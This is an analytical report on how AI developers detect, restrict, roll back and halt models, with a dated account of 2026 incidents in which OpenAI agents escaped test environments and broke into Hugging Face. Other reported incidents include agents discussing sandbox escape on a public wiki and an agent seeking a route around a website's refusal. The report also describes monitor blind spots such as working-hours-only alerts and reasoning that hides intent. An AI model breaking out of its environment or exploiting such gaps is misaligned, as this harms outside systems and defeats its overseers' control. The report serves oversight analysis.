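| First classifier alone | 9,900 | about 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,500 |
| Second stage that makes different mistakes | 9,405 | 10,000 | 48% | 200 |
| Second stage that makes many of the same mistakes | 9,405 | 300,000 | 3% | 3,200 |

In the extreme case, the second stage makes exactly the same mistakes as the first and removes none of them. The Stanford results suggest that using models with different designs only partly solves this problem. The five models had different architectures but had learned from the same collection of scans, and all five were still wrong on 138 cases that the product also got wrong. A second stage does better when it has different information from the first, such as the rest of the conversation or the results of an agent's commands.

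Reviewers also need a clear idea of what counts as a violation. "A monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against," Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express in *When AI agents slip the leash*. He was commenting on an OpenAI agent that had been asked to summarise public data on medical spending. When Australia's Medicare website denied it access by one route, the agent tried another. Arora thought a monitor should treat that sequence as a warning sign. But software routinely tries again when a web page fails to load, so someone first has to decide that an agent may not look for a way around a refusal.

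Classifiers for known harms are of little use against faults that nobody has thought of. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog a method that looks for such faults through users' reactions. A model searches past conversations for signs that an answer did not help, such as a user pasting the same error message three times and then giving up, and tries to identify the fault. It looks for these signs even when the user has not noticed a problem. The method can find faults that no test covered, but only after a user has reacted, so it protects later users more than the first one affected.

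Watching real use can also show that a test was misleading. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This result is at odds with the worry that models behave better when they suspect a test. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were somewhat useful for ranking models even where they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

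### What OpenAI discloses about its own monitoring

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described an expanded monitoring system with several stages. First, classifiers inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it produces text. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators check the agent's tool use, any written reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious findings go straight to the safety, security and research teams.

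OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces in the monitoring system, which may happen some time after the problem began. The target does not include the time staff then take to investigate, and a rule covers pausing the work if they cannot clear the alert. A 30-minute alert could be quick enough for a break-in that takes a day, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

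OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a trained model) that it monitors. For every $1 million of computing an agent uses, the monitors use about $200,000 more, though OpenAI says the figure varies substantially between workloads. A spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research and that customers will not pay for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost.

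Both figures come from the company, and the 30 minutes is a goal. In August they applied to evaluations and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The requirement covered this work when it involved tools and models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For the newer model Astra, it covered all use with tools. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the cost or speed of monitoring a public chatbot, because they come from a developer monitoring its own research, where it controls the computers and has no customers' privacy to protect.

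By the end of October the system also covered all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and selected external deployments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the company's checks on the monitors, including simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. When OpenAI replayed its records of the July attack, the new system alerted the security team long before the point where the agents had reached Hugging Face, Business Today reported in *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is encouraging, but because OpenAI expanded the system in response to this attack, the replay is better evidence that the system can catch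 a repeat than that it can catch something new.

The company has a longer record from monitoring its own staff's coding agents. It checked tens of millions of sessions over five months, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the monitor, and no real conversation reached the highest level. A small team can read the resulting seven or so alerts a day, so the flood of false flags in the invented example is avoidable at this scale. It is harder to know how many problems the monitor missed. It flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and others too, but employees can report only what they notice. The monitor also checked actions after the agent had taken them, though faster checks might eventually allow it to examine them beforehand.

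Much of this detection depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that a monitor with access to this text did far better than one that had only the model's actions and final answers. Monitoring also worked better when models reasoned for longer. Most of the advanced reasoning models in the study were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so".

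But research by Anthropic and others has shown that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told reporters that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company said it was taking the decline "very seriously", according to *Astra is hard to monitor*.

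Comparable figures from developers other than OpenAI are hard to find. Anthropic has published the cost and accuracy of Clio, but the accuracy figures measure how well it sorts past conversations by topic, so they cannot be compared with a target for raising an alarm. Results on written reasoning may become easier to compare because OpenAI has released data and code from its monitorability tests so that other developers can report how their own models do. It has also added results for several of its older models. Outsiders can run these tests only on models whose full reasoning they can see. OpenAI used three such models from other developers in its comparison: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, and Kimi K2 Thinking.

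## How developers restrict, roll back or stop a system

Once a monitor finds a problem, the developer has to decide how much of the system to interrupt, from blocking a single reply to withdrawing a model from all users. Milder interventions are usually faster because software carries them out under rules written in advance. Stronger ones need a decision by senior staff and also affect users who did nothing wrong.

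### Blocking replies and limiting accounts

Developers can set a rule that blocks a reply when a classifier flags the user's request or the model's draft answer. The rule withholds the answer before the user sees it, so blocking can work even against harms that take only seconds. However, classifiers also flag some harmless conversations. In the earlier example of a service with a billion conversations a day, blocking everything the first classifier flagged would interrupt about a million harmless ones daily.

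A company can also pass a request to a more cautious model. In September 2025, some ChatGPT users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model answered when the conversation turned to emotional or sensitive subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese account of the campaign to save GPT-4o. People in distress still got an answer, but users objected to the unannounced switch and started a petition against it.

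Developers can also have an agent's session paused automatically. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false, so a false alarm causes only a short delay. This works well when the agent's mistake would harm the user, who then has a reason to look closely. It protects other people less, because a user who wants the job finished may let the agent continue anyway.

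Developers can place limits on an account, which last longer than a blocked reply. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a model to predict which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, based on signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when it is used. The system automatically adds safeguards to those accounts. Adults misclassified as minors can remove the safeguards by sending a selfie to Persona, a verification company.

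Closing an account cuts the user off completely, so companies have more reason to involve staff. Anthropic's staff investigated before they removed the coordinated accounts that Clio had helped them find. Such an investigation can take days, and a determined user may open another account after the first is closed.

### Switching off a feature or restricting it

When a problem lies in one part of a system, the company can switch off that part for everyone. After OpenAI presented GPT-4o in May 2024, the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded like her. ITHome reports that OpenAI denied imitating her but suspended the voice. The rest of ChatGPT kept working. OpenAI acted after a public complaint about a problem that no classifier would have flagged.

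Settings are just as easy to change back, if someone knows they are wrong. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasons in two of ChatGPT's settings, and unintentionally did the same in a third, which was for users who had asked for longer reasoning. OpenAI restored the third setting on 4 February, 25 days later. The correction itself was probably quick, so most of the delay presumably came before anyone decided to make it.

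When a feature is useful to both attackers and defenders, a company can reserve it for people whose identity it has checked. OpenAI did this for cybersecurity in May 2026 with three levels of access, according to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026). Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 got the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got fewer refusals when they analysed malware or looked for software weaknesses. The most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for people authorised to test a system by attacking it. From June, verified users also had to use a phishing-resistant login, which was sensible because a stolen account would come with weaker safeguards. By August, OpenAI's *Changelog* listed two new tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

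The company bases this restriction on evidence about a model's abilities, so it can act before anyone has misused the model. The restriction also limits legitimate users who can't prove who they are or haven't yet applied. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of free software may need the same help as a bank's security team but find it harder to get. Vetting establishes only who someone is, so the company still has to monitor what approved users do.

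### The rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025

A rollback replaces the current version of a system with an earlier one. Unlike switching off a feature, it removes everything the update changed, including the improvements. The best-documented example is the rollback of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for most ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company built the update, why it released it and how it withdrew it.

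The update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal can reward agreement because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

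Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

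OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh this vague unease against good test results, and it decided to release the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was particularly weak evidence because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the flattery that makes a model harmful can also raise its score.

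OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
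| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Monitored use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

The first correction came more than three days after the release began, and OpenAI had fully restored the old version after about five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Changing the instructions was a useful stopgap because it didn't require changing the model. The rollback took longer because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

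Other faults can be much quicker to reverse. On 9 July 2025, a faulty code change disrupted some of OpenAI's services for 55 minutes, from 2:10 to 3:05 p.m., according to the company. Software can easily count failed requests, so a fault like this shows up almost immediately. Flattering answers are harder to detect because the requests succeed, and users may even give them a thumbs-up.

The rollback protected people from further flattery, but it could not help anyone who had already left a job or stopped a treatment with the model's encouragement. Users were also unlikely to guess that the model had changed. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had said too little. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted and compared the system prompts from before and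 after the rollback.

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates, add tests for sycophancy and let some volunteers try new versions early. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. This last promise matters most because in April the company had such a warning from testers but no rule requiring it to take the warning into account.

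### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Developers can withdraw a model without bringing back an earlier version. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace the other models in ChatGPT so that users would not have to pick one for each task. Only Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using the old models, for 60 days.

The change surprised many users, Willison (2025) observed the next day in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. One Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes described GPT-4o as more than a tool because it had helped the poster through anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI gave way almost immediately. In a statement on 8 August, reproduced by Willison (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, said Plus subscribers could keep using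 GPT-4o while the company watched how many did. OpenAI soon offered the model to all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reported. He said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people relied on in their work, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*.

The second attempt went more slowly and in stages.

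| Date | GPT-4o's availability |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT for most users |
| 8 August 2025 | Altman says Plus subscribers can keep it |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes it from ChatGPT again |
| 3 April 2026 | Business, Enterprise and Edu customers lose it in Custom GPTs, the chatbots they have set up for particular tasks |
| 23 October 2026 | Planned end of the oldest version in the API |
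| 14 January 2027 | Planned end of GPT-4o in the API |

Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports the last date in OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. If OpenAI keeps to it, the withdrawal will have taken a little over 17 months. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a model from the API, or three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires something faster. Businesses need the time to rebuild and test their software. Some may not know which models they depend on. Digital Matters warns website owners that one of their plugins may run on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI is shutting down on the same day.

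ChatGPT's users got much less notice. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later. It said that newer models now had more of the warmth that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners argued that this figure understated demand, because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months and free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. Of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025, 0.1% would be half a million people.

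This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. More than 30 people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters on 28 February. By October 2026, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, according to ITHome, and OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners' later demands.

People disagree about what the protests reveal. According to VentureBeat, one critic, Terre, argued that the campaign was evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its removal. The lawsuits lend this some support. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven further suits in November alleged that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. But removing the model was a real loss to some users, whether or not it harmed others. A study of nearly 1,500 posts by people who wanted to keep it found that some needed it for their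 work, while others valued it as a companion. ITHome cites a Forbes report that autistic users had found it helpful for sorting out their feelings and putting them into words.

Users' emotional dependence on GPT-4o delayed its removal from ChatGPT by about six months. Because OpenAI first withdrew the model for convenience, the case can't show how the company would act if it discovered an urgent danger. It does show why such a decision would be hard, since emotional dependence is a harm that might justify withdrawing a model but also makes people suffer when the model is withdrawn. A company that waits for stronger evidence of harm will usually have more dependent users by the time it acts.

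### Pausing training

A developer can also stop work on unreleased models. Current users keep what they already use, although they may wait longer for improvements. The developer bears most of the burden, which OpenAI described in August 2026 as great, including delays to its most advanced research.

OpenAI disclosed pauses that summer for several reasons. In July it reported that it had suspended its own staff's access to a model trained for long tasks, which had failed in ways that earlier tests did not cover. By then OpenAI had restored limited access, after writing new tests and building the monitor that can pause a session. After its agents broke into Hugging Face the same month, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one at a time. It also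 deactivated and encrypted a research prototype involved in the attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*.

On 18 August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Many jobs involving Astra, the model it thought might have critical hacking abilities, also had to wait until they could move to more secure computers.

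Another pause followed in September, after a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The pause covered certain training, evaluation and other work in which OpenAI's most capable models used tools. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Nobody outside the company depended on the model yet, so OpenAI could withhold it without disrupting users.

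At OpenAI, different people decide whether to halt a release and whether to stop an individual research job. A four-person panel led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). A panel can deliberate about a release for weeks, which is too slow when an agent is breaking into another company's computers. In such cases, OpenAI lets the teams that receive its alerts decide whether to stop the job.

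### How fast OpenAI can stop a research job

The rule that OpenAI announced in August 2026 applies to its most serious alerts, which concern likely violations of a critical security boundary. If the teams that receive such an alert cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they think the alert is probably false.

In the September incident, the monitor detected what the model was doing and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the job did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected. Staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped, and someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

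In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut a research job off from its models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works.

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code obtains a unique number from Control Room. Any job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to run.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
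3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring system tells Control Room to mark the number as terminated. The engine then refuses the job's requests.

Stopping a job does not depend on the job's own code, which matters because researchers change that code often. Control Room is also "fail-closed", meaning that the engines reject every request if the service breaks down. This makes it harder for a job to escape control during a failure, but it also interrupts harmless research.

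OpenAI gives 35 seconds as the maximum time between Control Room's receipt of an instruction and the end of the model's output. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions that saves the engines from asking Control Room every time. With OpenAI's targets for the earlier steps, the total is

30 minutes to raise an alert + 30 minutes to decide + 35 seconds to halt = 60 minutes and 35 seconds.

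That is about an hour from when a concern surfaces in the monitoring system, so the full response time may be longer. Staff may not need the full half hour to decide, and none of it is needed if a monitoring system triggers the stop automatically.

Stopping a system within an hour would still limit a break-in that takes a day, and it would have roughly halved the two-hour data exposure at Meta. Even the final 35 seconds would be too slow for a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Control Room also stops only the model's output. The rest of the job may keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, so a program that an agent has already started might still finish its work. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results, or figures on how often it has used Control Room or how often false alarms have stopped a job.

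All these times concern OpenAI's research infrastructure. Raj says the computers that serve the public are more centralised and have their own systems for taking a model down, but doesn't say how long those systems take. The 24-hour rollback of GPT-4o is a poor guide to the speed of an emergency shutdown, because OpenAI was replacing one working version with another and had time to be careful. An emergency shutdown might be much faster, but it would leave users without a model until the company provided another.

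### Why nobody can recall published weights

All these interventions depend on the developer's control over the computers that run the model, and a developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights, the model's trained parameters. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them, run them without an internet connection or retrain the model to stop it refusing requests. The developer can delete its own download page and ask other websites to do the same, which makes new copies harder to find. But it cannot delete existing copies, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. In the Marketing AI Institute's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, Roetzer remarked that "you can't roll these things back" if the model is open.

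In July 2026, a coalition of GPT-4o supporters led by an Austrian digital rights organisation called on OpenAI to publish the weights of the model's March 2025 version. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, ITHome reported. Those ratings are relevant, but they don't cover emotional dependence, the harm at issue in the lawsuits. OpenAI also couldn't undo publication if later evidence showed that the harm was widespread. As a fallback, the coalition asked OpenAI to promise not to delete the model, which would let the company decide about publication later.

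Open models also limit what a developer can achieve by withdrawing a model it hosts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that open models lag about four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a developer releases a model and withdraws it the same day because it is unusually good at finding ways into banks' computers. If the estimate holds for that skill, an equally good open model will appear about four months later, and nobody will be able to withdraw it. The withdrawal gives the banks those four months to repair their software, or only one month if the developer waits three months to act. The lag is an average, so the delay for a particular skill could be longer or shorter.

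Withdrawal is more useful when the danger comes from a fault in one widely used product. The rollback in April 2025 stopped the flattery for nearly everyone who used ChatGPT, because few people would run a flattering model themselves, however good open models were. A few might, since *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were building their own versions of GPT-4o before it left ChatGPT in February 2026. If someone runs such a replacement at home on an open model, no company can see when a conversation becomes dangerous or step in.

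## How quickly the incidents of 2026 were noticed and reported

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had accessed computers or websites without permission. For some of these incidents, the companies published the date the problem began and the date they discovered it, so their response times can be compared with the harm window. The table covers seven disclosures from that year. A blank cell marks a missing date.

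| What happened | When it began | When the developer knew | When those affected or a government heard | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; Hugging Face on 20 July, from OpenAI | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent looked for a way around a refusal on Australia's Medicare website | 18 June | August | 10 September | |
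| OpenAI agents posted messages on a German wiki | May | | | 4 September |
| An OpenAI model attacked a real website during an outside company's test | | | | By 5 August |
| Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests | April | | | 30 July |
| A Google model breached an outside system during a test | May | | | September |
| An OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September, within 15 minutes | | By 25 September |

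In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days after the event. OpenAI found out in August, so it took 44 to 74 days to notice the event and another 10 to 40 days to report it, depending on the exact date. A better monitor could have shortened only the time OpenAI took to notice.

Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins on 30 July, three to four months after the earliest, and Google confirmed its breach three to five months after it happened. The dates don't show how much of each delay passed before the company found out and how much passed before it published. Infosecurity Magazine reports four cases at Anthropic in all, and says Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

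### Outsiders who noticed first

Sometimes the first person to see a problem works for neither the developer nor a government. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 different names on a public German wiki over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). The activity began in May, and the agents kept posting after the wiki's administrator started deleting their pages, as eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reported. The administrator had evidence of the problem while it was happening, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. Outside researchers made the case public in September.

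In another case, Irregular, a company that tests the security of OpenAI's models, invented a target for a hacking exercise. The target's name happened to match a real web domain. A setup mistake let the model reach the internet, where it attacked the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise (Willison, 2026). A monitor that read the model's reasoning might have found nothing wrong, because the model seemed to be doing what the testers had asked. To catch the attack, someone would have had to notice that traffic was leaving the test environment.

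### Which incidents are missing

Most of these cases arose in tests or training, so they are poor evidence about how often agents misbehave in products. In the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. It later built an evaluation of how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during such tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut that tendency more than a hundredfold.

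Problems should be easier to notice in a test than in a product, because the developer controls the whole test setting. Slow detection in tests therefore suggests that problems in products would also be noticed slowly, even if they are rarer.

The table also leaves out every incident that nobody has noticed, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose ten break-ins happen in June, and companies find five within a month and the other five after a year. Anyone who collects the known cases in September will conclude that companies always notice within a month.

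Companies may also keep quiet about incidents they have found. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, told The Indian Express that he believed the attack on Hugging Face was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). The seven disclosures therefore cannot establish a rate of incidents or a typical response time. They are more useful for finding out how long each stage of a response took, and the attack on Hugging Face has by far the most detailed record.

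### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They searched online for solutions and came to suspect that Hugging Face had some. OpenAI had noticed related activity at least three times before the break-in, according to its technical report of 26 August.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next | Days until the break-in |
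|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who later handled the July response were unaware of the board's existence | About 46 |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run | The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop | 14 |
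| 5 July | An alert followed an outage, and staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and made repairs | 6 |

In June, the records existed, the tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the right test within the two weeks available. The response failed because the people on call were not convinced that the run was dangerous. A faster or more accurate detector would have helped only if its alerts had also convinced them.

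OpenAI tried to fix the problem in July, but the fix failed. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board. The last step of the oversight loop, checking that an intervention has worked, is meant to catch this kind of failure.

OpenAI has conceded that some of these early signals could have led it to respond sooner, as Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The concession is fair, though important alerts are easier to pick out after a disaster. To judge the decision of 27 June, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts the staff received that month and how many proved harmless.

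The workload may be part of the explanation. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often runs many evaluations at once, and that these sometimes produce data faster than staff can follow, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. OpenAI's monitors, which read models' written reasoning, covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests involved in the attack.

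When OpenAI later searched its records, it found that during one of the training runs behind the main attacking model, agents had increasingly probed parts of the system outside their task and exchanged messages without permission. A weekly chart of these events could have revealed the trend, if anyone had been counting them at the time.

### From the break-in to the disclosure

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. They took control of several groups of servers less than 13 hours after gaining a first foothold, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

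Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, so the company must have noticed it on about the first day. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

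OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. (Willison's timeline puts this enquiry under 16 July.) On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them. The two companies realised only then that they were probably investigating the same incident.

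OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in and six days after Hugging Face had ended it, and it concerned OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face's security team limited the harm there without help. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement, on 21 July, that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity itself. At a company with a weaker security team, the intruders might have remained for another week.

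OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July, soon after its alert, but shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the main attacking model's family had stopped. It then found another saved version, which it shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. A developer that trains many variants of a model needs an up-to-date list of them to be sure it has stopped them all.

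Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices checking part of this history. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses mostly on 7 to 13 July, so what is known about the earlier warnings, the best evidence of slow decisions, depends more on OpenAI's own account.

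The investigators also used AI models to review the records, and these models were often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous". OpenAI's new monitoring system also relies on models to investigate suspicious activity, so an agent's plausible excuse could delay an alert.

### Replaying the attack with new monitors

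After the attack, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and ran the recorded activity through the new system. In August it said its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. According to Business Today, OpenAI said in October that the alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents first left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had then taken the full half hour OpenAI allows for a decision, and the shutdown had taken 35 seconds, the agents would have stopped more than 29 hours before the break-in.

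OpenAI said it believed the warning would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents well before they could reach outside services, according to The Tribune. That is plausible, but a replay of a past incident is weaker evidence than catching a new one.

The main difficulty is hindsight. For the reviews it published in August, OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at finding the same kinds of behaviour. If the October replay used those improved monitors, OpenAI was testing them partly on the attack it had used to improve them.

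A replay of one attack also can't measure false alarms, so a useless monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score. False alarms already limit how OpenAI uses its alerts, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the company's October post. Alerts can go out at any hour only for its most advanced training. For other work they go out only during working hours, and for staff's use of coding agents they are switched off.

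These limits could matter a great deal. In July the agents escaped on a weekday, so even if alerts went out only during working hours, someone would probably have seen one before the break-in on Saturday. If similar agents escaped from a test on a Friday night and took 30 hours to find a target, they would break in on Sunday morning, but an alert restricted to working hours would not reach anyone until Monday.

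The replay also did not test how staff would respond to an alert. On 27 June, staff received a real alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. OpenAI's 30-minute rule should make that mistake less likely, but a recording of the agents cannot show whether tired or busy staff will follow it.

Diario TI notes that no independent party has published a validation of the replay. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's monitoring, but they tested the version from before the expansion. A more convincing test would use attacks that outsiders had designed and kept secret from the monitors' developers, and would mix them with ordinary work to measure false alarms too.

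### The incident of 20 September

In a new incident in September, an OpenAI research model reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reported. This is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI did not know in advance what the model would do or when.

In July the equivalent alert came eight days after the break-in, so detection in September was several hundred times faster. Much of the gain may have come from having monitors switched on, since none of OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were running on the July tests. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain came from wider coverage and how much from better detection.

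The later steps were slower. About two and a half hours passed before someone shut the job down by hand, so detection took only about a tenth of the response time. As in June, most of the delay came after a person had seen the alert.

One success is also very weak evidence of how often the monitors work. A monitor that catches only one such incident in five still has a 20% chance of catching the first one. To estimate the catch rate, OpenAI would also need to count the incidents its monitors missed, and it may not learn of those until an outsider complains or someone searches old records.

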